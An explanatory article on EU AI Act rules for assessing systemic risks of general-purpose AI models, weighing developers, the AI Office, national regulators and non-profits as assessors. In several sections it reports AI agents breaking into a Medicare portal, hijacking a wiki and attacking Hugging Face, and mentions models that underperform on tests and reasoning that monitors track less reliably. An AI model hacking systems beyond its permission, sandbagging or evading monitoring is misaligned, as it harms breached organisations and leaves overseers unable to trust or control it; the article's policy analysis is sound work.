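# Who should assess the systemic risks of general-purpose AI: developers, the EU AI Office, national regulators or non-profit organisations

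## What a systemic risk assessment contains and who carries it out today

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most capable of these models. Each developer must assess whether its own model could cause harm on a very large scale, reduce the risk where necessary, and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Critics want the AI Office, national regulators or non-profit organisations to do some or all of the assessment instead.

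### Which models and which risks the law covers

The Act defines a risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

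The definition is tied to the most advanced models, so it may exclude a serious harm that much weaker models can also cause. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, mention software that uses a language model to sort job applications and disadvantages candidates by gender or race. They find it uncertain whether the Act would treat such discrimination as a systemic risk. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more broadly that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty. If so, whoever applies the definition has real discretion over what counts as a systemic risk.

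The law first uses computing power to decide which models fall under the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A developer can contest this by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. According to the Commission, the criteria include the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

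The threshold strongly affects who could do the assessing, because a public body that could study the models of a few companies in depth might be unable to do the same for hundreds. In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under them. They warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds within a few years. Their statement opens the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the rules from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation.

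The developer's duties are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, and there are four of them:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

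The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, explains how to assess a systemic risk, which the article itself does not do. Developers may rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties until a European harmonised standard replaces it. A developer that follows neither still has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign.

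According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that three weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk.

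### The steps of the assessment

A company that has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that describes how it assesses systemic risk, what risk it will accept and why, and at which points in development it will run lighter tests. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. The company must then carry out a full assessment before it puts the model on the market, and another whenever something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

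The developer first identifies the risks. It compiles a list of its own, starting from the broad types of harm in the legal definition, and keeps those that qualify as systemic. The Code's examples range from major accidents to privacy, discrimination, public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power. Whatever ends up on that list, every signatory must also assess four specified risks:

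- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example against critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

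For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. For cyber offence, one scenario could be a criminal group of modest skill using the model to break into hospital networks. The Code requires only that the scenarios be "appropriate", so the developer judges how many to write and in how much detail.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the particular model. Signatories gather it from research literature, records of past incidents, market analyses, forecasts, interviews with experts and surveys of the public. In the hospital case, it would include past attacks on hospitals and tools attackers can already get elsewhere.

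The next step is model evaluation, which tests what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how both change when it has tools or works inside a larger system. The methods include question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Weak attempts to draw out a model's abilities make it look safer than it is, so the developer has to at least match the effort and skill of the people who would misuse it in the risk scenario. The tests must also allow for a model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. With some exceptions, independent external evaluators must also test the model.

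Risk modelling means working out how the abilities a model shows in tests could lead to real harm. If a model solves most of a set of hacking exercises, for example, somebody still has to work out whether attackers could get access to it, get past its safeguards, break into a hospital's network and do damage before the defenders react. The risk estimate that follows gives the probability and severity of that harm. It may be a single word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages beside a range of damage in euros. Because the Code allows such different formats, two developers can both follow it and produce estimates that are very hard to compare.

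Then the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. The Code sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

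Monitoring continues after release through user feedback, incident reports, rewards for people who find flaws, and access for outside researchers. A serious incident or a change in how people use the model can reopen the assessment.

The AI Office learns the outcome from the Model Report. The developer uses this report to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, state what conditions would invalidate that conclusion, and describe how it decided to release the model. The report also contains all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by external evaluators. The developer normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip parts of the process, including the external tests, for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one that has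 already been through it.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full version can arrive up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office's approval before release.

### Five jobs inside one assessment

Carrying out a systemic risk assessment involves several jobs, which require different skills and different kinds of authority. People who agree that developers should not "assess themselves" may have different jobs in mind.

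The choice of which risks count as systemic determines what assessors look for. Skill in testing models is of limited help in making that choice, because it depends on which harms the public most needs protection from and how the legal definition applies to them.

Setting the acceptable level of risk is also a value judgement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published safety documentation for its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment (how far its aims match what people intend) as the main safeguard. Lena argues that more evaluators would not have settled whether this was acceptable, because they would still have graded the model against OpenAI's own standards.

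Producing the evidence means running the evaluations, modelling the risk and making the estimates. This is most of the technical work, but it also involves value judgements. Martino Lena notes that when Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. That choice errs towards overstating what the model can do. Counting refusals as failures would have risked missing a dangerous capability.

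Whoever checks the evidence needs enough independence to disagree and enough access to find out whether they should. They can read the report closely, ask for the underlying data, or repeat some of the tests.

Deciding what happens to the model ultimately depends on legal power. A developer can choose to hold back its own model, but only a public authority can force it to. After a series of incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

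| Job | Who does it today | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks count | EU legislators define systemic risk, the Code names four risks, and the developer identifies any others | The AI Office and the scientific panel can supply information that the developer has to take into account |
| Setting the acceptable level | The developer | The AI Office receives the criteria and the reasons for them |
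| Producing the evidence | The developer | Independent external evaluators run tests of their own, with exceptions |
| Checking the evidence | The AI Office, which can demand information and run its own evaluations | The developer's internal auditors; the scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office |
| Deciding what happens to the model | The developer, before release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

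National regulators hardly appear in the table because the AI Office enforces the rules on models, while they mostly deal with AI products.

The developer has the main role in three of the five jobs and shares the other two. Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A developer can meet this commitment by giving support and monitoring, including the risk assessments themselves, to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This partly separates the people who assess a model from those who want to launch it, although both still work for the company that sells it.

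### The range of possible allocations

Today the developer assesses systemic risks and a public authority reviews the assessment, which is near one end of the range of possible arrangements. The smallest changes would keep this division of work but give the reviewer more information. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life cycle at which developers make value judgements, such as how to count a refusal. Developers would still make those judgements as they saw fit, but they would have to disclose each one in a form that lets outsiders compare companies.

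Third-party audits before a model's release would strengthen outside testing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts about such audits. Between 62 and 87 per cent, depending on the area of risk, agreed that they would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98 per cent thought them technically feasible. The survey supports adding auditors, but it is weaker evidence for replacing the developer as assessor, since auditors can examine an assessment that the developer has made.

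Outside assessors could also work inside the company. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the leading AI laboratories, and the European AI Office has announced a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The effect of such a proposal would depend on whether the assessors only observe the developer's tests or run their own and have a say in the conclusions.

Other proposals would transfer a whole task from developers to another body, and their effects depend heavily on which task. A regulator could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the testing to developers. Companies would no longer make that central judgement, and the regulator would need comparatively few testers, but it would have to keep its limits up to date. Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic because the technology moves so fast. Alternatively, a public or non-profit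 body could produce the evidence and leave the decision to the developer. That body would need many specialists, a lot of computing power and deep access to the model, and the developer could still judge the risk acceptable by its own criteria.

At the far end, an outside body would choose the risks, set the limits, run the tests and draw the conclusions, and the developer could release the model only with permission. A public authority could in principle do all of this, though somebody else would then have to check its work. A non-profit organisation could do most of it, but could block a release only if legislators gave it public powers or a regulator acted on its findings. Even then, the developer would still do some of the assessment, because the Code's lighter tests take place during training, when the company may be the only party that knows what the model can do.

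## Reasons to take the assessment away from developers

Critics of self-assessment usually start with the developer's financial interest in releasing its model. They also argue that one company cannot see every systemic risk, that large developers have had too much influence over which risks count, that separate assessments waste effort and burden small companies, and that a private company should not decide how much danger the public has to accept. These arguments support taking different parts of the assessment away from developers.

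### The developer's conflict of interest

The argument runs as follows:

- The developer earns the profit from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.
- A systemic risk assessment involves many judgement calls, from the choice of scenarios to the acceptable level of risk.
- An assessor who gains from release will tend to make those calls in favour of release.
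- Somebody without that interest should therefore do the assessment.

An invented example illustrates the first premise. A developer can release a model now, or first spend three months on safeguards that would eliminate the risk of a certain cyberattack. The delay would cost the developer €300 million in profit. If it releases the model now, there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack that causes €50 billion in damage, of which the developer would have to pay €5 billion in compensation.

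| | For the developer | For society, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from releasing now | €300 million | €300 million |
| Damage if the attack happens | €5 billion | €50 billion |
| Expected damage at 1 per cent | €50 million | €500 million |
| Expected result of releasing now | Gain of €250 million | Loss of €200 million |

Delaying release is better for the company only if the chance of an attack is above 6 per cent (€300 million divided by €5 billion), but it is better for society from 0.6 per cent. Between those figures, a profit-maximising company would release a model that it should have delayed, even if its assessment were honest and accurate. Moving only the testing to an outside body would not help, because the developer would see the same 1 per cent estimate and still release the model.

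The choice of tester matters once somebody else can act on the result. If a regulator blocked every model with a risk above 0.6 per cent, the developer would gain €250 million by reporting 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. It could do this without lying, by writing fewer scenarios or by ending its search for dangerous abilities a little earlier.

The example leaves out the model's users. If they would gain another €250 million from getting it three months sooner, releasing it now would be better for society too, by €50 million. Companies rarely capture all the benefits of their products, so a developer can in principle also be too cautious.

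There is little direct evidence on how often developers skew their assessments, and it is mixed. METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that an Anthropic risk report understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating, whereas OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra look more capable of harm by counting refusals as successes.

Legislators could also reduce the conflict of interest without moving the assessment, by making developers pay for the damage they cause. If the developer in the example had to pay €30 billion of the damage, its expected cost would be €300 million and it would gain nothing by hurrying. This would not work if the damage exceeded what the company could pay, which is quite possible with the worst systemic risks. Outside assessors also have their own interests. Officials may fear blame for an accident more than blame for delaying a useful model, and a non-profit organisation may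 depend on developers for access. The conflict of interest is therefore a strong reason to let someone else set the acceptable level of risk and check the evidence, but a weaker reason to stop developers from producing evidence.

### Late disclosure: the Medicare breach

A developer's interests can also affect what it tells others about incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

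OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI explained that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

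Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures.

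OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the breach and another four to send the email. It says it only learned of the breach in August. If so, the first delay came from poor monitoring, and taking the risk assessment away from the company would not by itself have shortened it. During the second delay, the Australian government was still unaware of a breach that OpenAI knew about. A conflict of interest could explain this, but so could the time needed to investigate one finding in an enormous review.

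Two other incidents from 2026 show the same difficulty. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks that the agents were targeting the site, so ignorance cannot explain the silence. OpenAI may well have been unaware at first of the second incident, in July, when one of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the FBI knew about it.

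The Australian government was also slow. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Informing a public authority is of limited use if nobody there recognises the information's importance.

The prime minister's department, PM&C, reviewed the case, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* describes the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure as "inadequate". The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also acknowledges that developers have the best view of what their models can do and how they behave. Australia now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after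 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach is good evidence for reporting deadlines and for penalties when companies miss them, but much weaker evidence about the quality of OpenAI's formal risk assessments.

### What experts preferred in 2024

Two years earlier, experts rated incident reporting very highly in a survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues, reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The researchers invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 answered. The respondents rated 27 measures that developers could take, separately for four areas of risk. The ranges below run from the area with the least agreement to the area with the most.

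| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Limits on risk or capabilities, set by a third party | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents also put third-party audits among the ten measures they would combine. They clearly wanted outside scrutiny, but they rated risk assessments before release equally highly, and the survey did not ask who should do them. Several commented that the value of such assessments depends heavily on the assessor's independence, and some warned that companies' internal assessments could be biased towards release.

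Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, while 61 came from universities and non-profit organisations. The researchers asked everyone to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. The results therefore cannot show whether the AI Office or anyone else could do the work well. They also reflect opinion from when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models.

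### Risks that come from many models together

Even a developer with no conflict of interest can assess only what it can observe. Some large-scale harms come from interactions among many models, users and institutions. A developer can test its own model thoroughly, but it knows much less about its competitors' models and what its customers do. If both claims are true, separate assessments will miss some systemic risks however careful each developer is, and an assessor who can observe more than any one developer has to look for them.

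Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, supply the most detailed account of such harms. They start from finance, where systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system, as when local bank failures in the 1930s set off failures elsewhere. They distinguish four levels at which AI could cause something similar:

- Many organisations depend on one model, so a single flaw affects them all. A biased language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
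- Several models fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. Financial institutions that use such models could all react to a shock in the same way and make it worse.
- A platform spreads what a model produces. The authors' example is the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale on the social network X.
- Institutions build a model into important decisions. Police forces that use predictions based on biased records may keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods.

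Simultaneous failures of several models are the hardest for a developer to detect. Suppose that three banks use models from three developers, and that each model misreads a certain kind of market shock one time in a hundred. If the errors are independent, all three models will be wrong together one time in a million. If the models learned the same mistake from the same data, they could all be wrong together close to one time in a hundred. Each developer's tests would find an error rate of 1 per cent in both cases. To discover the difference, somebody has to run the same tests on all three models and compare the results.

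The argument is less convincing for the other levels. A developer can find a bias in its own model, even if it does not know everyone who relies on that model. Sometimes one company controls both the model and the platform. Hacker and colleagues argue that Microsoft, for example, has to consider both the model and how putting it into its search engine, Bing, changes the way people find information.

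A new assessor, such as the AI Office, would also have to apply the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that this definition neglects interactions, which are central to systemic risk in finance. They propose broadening it and joining up assessments under the AI Act with those under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but they do not propose a different assessor. Their account does support an additional assessment across developers, which would still need evidence about each model. The AI Office already has some of the necessary material because it receives every signatory's Model Report, though the reports' different formats make comparison difficult.

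### The dispute over which risks count

Large developers had organised their safety work around certain risks before the EU began drafting its Code, and the drafters needed a text that developers would sign. Critics concluded that the Code's list of risks would reflect what large companies were already willing to study, and that outsiders should choose them.

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from late 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of AI in research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face objected in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the draft followed definitions put forward by some large developers and neglected likelier harms. It was especially worried about accidents from hasty commercial use. For example, faulty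 AI-written code could cause a global computer outage, or an authority could rely on a model's flawed summary of someone's history when deciding on unemployment benefits. Hugging Face wanted a group independent of the developers, such as the scientific panel, to direct the research into risks. Developers would supply information and apply the findings to their own models.

Hugging Face has its own interest in which risks are listed, because it runs a leading platform for sharing AI models and many of its users are small or open developers who would find some of the listed risks expensive to assess. Later events have also counted against some of its judgements. It called biological and similar risks remote and loss of control speculative, and in March 2025 it compared loss of control to science fiction. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Large companies may have shaped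 the list to suit themselves, but at least some of the dangers on it were real.

The dispute grew in March 2025, when the third draft made it compulsory to assess four risks (the four in the final Code) and moved risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, to an optional list. Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, including the European Parliament's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission to object. They said they had never meant such assessments to be voluntary, and that a code of practice could not narrow a law that legislators had agreed.

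The drafters had left fundamental rights to other laws and to the rules on AI products. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, argues that these leave large gaps. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also argues that advanced capabilities can create risks to fundamental rights, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

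CDT also noted that, under the third draft, external assessors had to examine only the systemic risks that the developer had identified. If the developer overlooked discrimination, the assessor did not have to point this out. Adding an independent assessor would therefore have done little to reduce the developer's control over which risks were examined.

The final Code of July 2025 was a compromise. It names fundamental rights among the types of risk that developers must consider when listing risks, so they can no longer treat the subject as optional from the start. But the four specified risks stayed the same, and Hacker and colleagues find only a limited reference to fundamental rights in them, under harmful manipulation. They doubt that developers and the AI Office will give much attention to risks beyond those four.

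The developer's discretion also comes from the words "specific to" in the legal definition. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The narrowest covers very little, because it requires a whole type of harm to be unique to the most advanced models, and older models can also assist cyberattacks or discriminate. The broadest covers a great deal, including risks that only involve abilities advanced models share with others, such as writing text. They favour a reading in between, under which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. They include large-scale discrimination, although they admit that the evidence on model size and bias is mixed. False statements are a harder case, because better models make fewer of them but may make them more convincing, so a developer could leave them out of its assessment in good faith.

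Carey expects developers to favour risks that they can quantify and model technically, because that is their expertise. An outside body might choose a wider range, but people would still disagree about which risks to include. Hugging Face wanted less attention to biological weapons and more to failures in everyday use, while CDT wanted fundamental rights on the compulsory list of risks. Scholars cited by Hacker and colleagues argue that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can give defensible but incompatible accounts of systemic risk, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between them. A public authority could at least be required to publish its reasons and answer objections. It could also update the list while developers continued testing.

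### Duplicated work and small developers

Every developer that assesses the risk of cyberattacks on hospitals needs a background study of past attacks and existing tools, whatever its own model can do. If such a study costs €2 million, ten developers will spend €20 million on largely the same information. That €2 million is 0.1 per cent of annual costs for a company that spends €2 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one that spends €20 million. A shared body could do the study once, which would save money and help small companies compete.

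Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) argues that small developers face a further difficulty because there is no scientific consensus on how to assess three of the four compulsory risks, cyber offence being the exception. A large company can pay staff to produce tests that look relevant, but small and open developers depend on methods the research community has developed together, so they have no established way to show that they have been careful enough.

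The drafters had answered that the rules would probably apply to only a handful of companies. Hugging Face did not believe this, because smaller teams were already building very capable models, partly from openly available components. A few months later the drafters themselves warned about the threshold, which strengthens Hugging Face's case.

Some repetition is still useful, because two teams that study the same danger separately may notice each other's mistakes, whereas an error by a single central assessor would affect every model it examined. Tests of one model also don't duplicate tests of another. And outside assessment creates work for developers, who have to arrange access, prepare documents and answer questions.

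A cheaper remedy would be for developers to share more of what they find. The second draft of the Code encouraged larger companies to share evaluation results and data, but according to Hugging Face, the third draft discouraged it. Public funding for common threat studies and test methods would help more. Neither measure would require taking the assessment of individual models away from developers.

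### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

The remaining argument would apply even if developers were competent, unbiased and fully informed. Accepting a chance of disaster is a value judgement about other people's safety. In a democracy, people who make such judgements for the public should be accountable to the public. A company's managers are accountable mainly to its owners, so they should not decide how much risk is acceptable.

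This argument is somewhat stronger because the Code lets each developer define its own limit. Carey adds that companies whose models create systemic risk helped to write the Code, and therefore their own obligations. He thinks this weakens the legitimacy of the rules, although more than a thousand interested parties took part, including academics and civil society groups. Hacker and colleagues cite a related worry about how much political discretion the law delegates, and to whom. Financial regulators have fairly explicit mandates and indicators of systemic risk, which AI regulators do not yet have.

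Elected politicians gave developers the duty to assess when they adopted the AI Act, which is a reasonable defence of self-assessment in general. But it does not cover every later decision. The negotiators' protest over fundamental rights shows that the people who delegated the work can disagree with how others carry it out.

Experts agreed less about having a third party set limits than about the other measures in the table above. Depending on the area of risk, between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that limits set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards organisation, would be effective. This may be partly because even a legitimate limit can be a bad one if the people who set it do not understand the technology or take too long to revise it.

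The argument also favours some of the proposed replacements more than others. Officials in the AI Office are not elected, but they work for the Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss. A non-profit has no such connection to voters. It could measure a risk and publish the result, but it has hardly more democratic claim than the developer to decide how much of that risk people must accept.

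## Reasons to leave the assessment with developers

The main practical reason to leave systemic risk assessment with developers is that an outside body would need their help with almost every step. Supporters of self-assessment also argue that whoever creates a risk should be accountable for it, that public procedures are too slow, that sharing dangerous material makes theft more likely, and that taxpayers should not have to pay for the study of private products.

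### What only the developer knows

A developer knows what data it used to train its model, which internal tests went badly, and how unreleased versions behaved before it added safeguards. It can also test the model during training. If it finds that the model has become surprisingly good at planning cyberattacks, it can return to an earlier stage and continue with different data. An assessor who first sees the finished model can recommend filters or limits on access, but by then changing the model itself would be slow and expensive.

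Some risks arise before there is a product to assess, because developers use new models internally. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was one such model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside reviews largely leave out this internal use.

A public body could still obtain much of the developer's knowledge. The Commission can demand documents, and signatories of the Code must describe in their Model Reports how they plan to develop a model over the next six months. EU legislators faced a similar imbalance when they revised the law on defective products. In the preamble, published by the Council of the European Union, they acknowledge that manufacturers are better informed than the people their products injure. They therefore required manufacturers to disclose evidence and made it easier for injured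 people to prove their case.

However, documents alone may not be enough, because they can omit the judgement calls that Martino Lena wants developers to disclose, such as when to stop testing. An official who reads the results afterwards might not realise the developer had a choice.

Developers can also be badly informed about their own models, as OpenAI apparently was for weeks after the Medicare breach. Their knowledge is a good reason to let them run the tests during training and supply most of the evidence, but not to let them make the final decision about what the evidence means.

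### Responsibility for the risk

Many people think a company that creates a risk should pay to study it. The EU applied this principle in its 2006 chemicals reform, which made manufacturers responsible for producing safety data. Making developers pay can also improve their models, because a model whose safety is hard to demonstrate then costs more to launch, giving them a reason to build a different one. They would lose this incentive if a public body assessed models for free.

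Existing laws mostly leave the assessment with developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions have at least one provision on risk assessment. The EU and South Korea make risk assessment a binding duty for companies.

But a company can pay for an assessment and be responsible for the consequences without carrying it out itself, just as car owners pay someone else to test whether their cars are roadworthy.

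Experts consider developers, among others, highly responsible for the risks of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing others' anonymous ratings and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

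Each expert assessed only those of the 24 risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. For each risk, they scored how responsible seven groups were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

| Group | Typical median rating for responsibility |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks |
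| People affected by AI who do not necessarily use it | 2–3 for most risks |

If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10 per cent. These figures may be too high, because people who are worried about AI are probably more likely to join such a study.

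Saeri and colleagues do not conclude that developers should act alone. They call for measures such as regulation, liability and compulsory insurance to change the incentives, because a developer that slows down for safety can fall behind its competitors while most of the benefit goes to other people. They also warn that when many organisations share responsibility, they may all fail to act on it.

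Respondents gave a single rating for responsibility, which the study defined as a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. They were not asked who should assess risks, so someone who wanted developers to run the tests and regulators to check them could have given both groups a 5. The results are good evidence against relieving developers of responsibility, but not for choosing self-assessment over a division of the work.

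### Liability after public approval

Assessment by a public authority could make developers less careful. A company that expects officials to look for dangers has less reason to look for them itself, and after an accident it could tell a court that the authority had found the risk acceptable.

Suppose the AI Office approves a model, and a hospital uses it as an agent to manage its computer systems. The agent switches off equipment it should have left on, and a patient dies. The family sues the developer.

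The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the main EU law on such claims. It covers products, including software, that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. A developer is liable for a defective product, meaning one less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, even if the developer was not careless. It can escape liability by proving that the product's compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. But according to the preamble published by the Council of the European Union, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect.

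Approval by the AI Office would not normally meet this test, because permission to sell a model does not force the developer to make it defective. The exemption might apply if the law had required the developer to remove a safeguard that would have stopped the agent. The family would not receive less compensation if the AI Office had overlooked the danger, because a third party's mistakes do not reduce the developer's liability.

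An official assessment could still help the developer indirectly. The directive exempts defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and the developer could argue that even a specialised authority had found nothing. This would be some evidence that the defect was undiscoverable, but a court could also conclude that the authority had carried out a poor assessment.

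If a product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product is defective unless the developer proves otherwise. According to Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability*, these requirements include those in the AI Act. It is uncertain whether courts would count the duty to assess systemic risk among them. If they did, transferring that duty to a public body could weaken injured people's claims, because a careless assessment would no longer be a violation by the developer.

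The directive also covers only part of the damage that systemic risks could cause. Individuals can claim for death, injury, and the loss of private property or data. The hospital could not use it to claim for lost income, nor could anyone claim for a manipulated election. Such claims depend on other laws, often national ones. Where a court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, an official finding that the risk was acceptable could strongly influence its decision.

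Legislators could reduce this problem by stating that a public assessment does not relieve developers of their own duties. EU law already gives the Code of Practice little legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains that only harmonised standards give developers a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they comply unless evidence shows otherwise. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU law, has also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The risk that approval will shield developers therefore calls for careful drafting, but it is a fairly weak reason to reject public assessment.

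### The pace of releases

Gomez and colleagues, citing data from 2024, put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. The Code's minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations and its allowance of 15 for a late Model Report total only seven weeks. If a public procedure took six months, the developer would have a newer model ready before officials had finished assessing the old one, even though six months would be quick compared with the approval of a new medicine.

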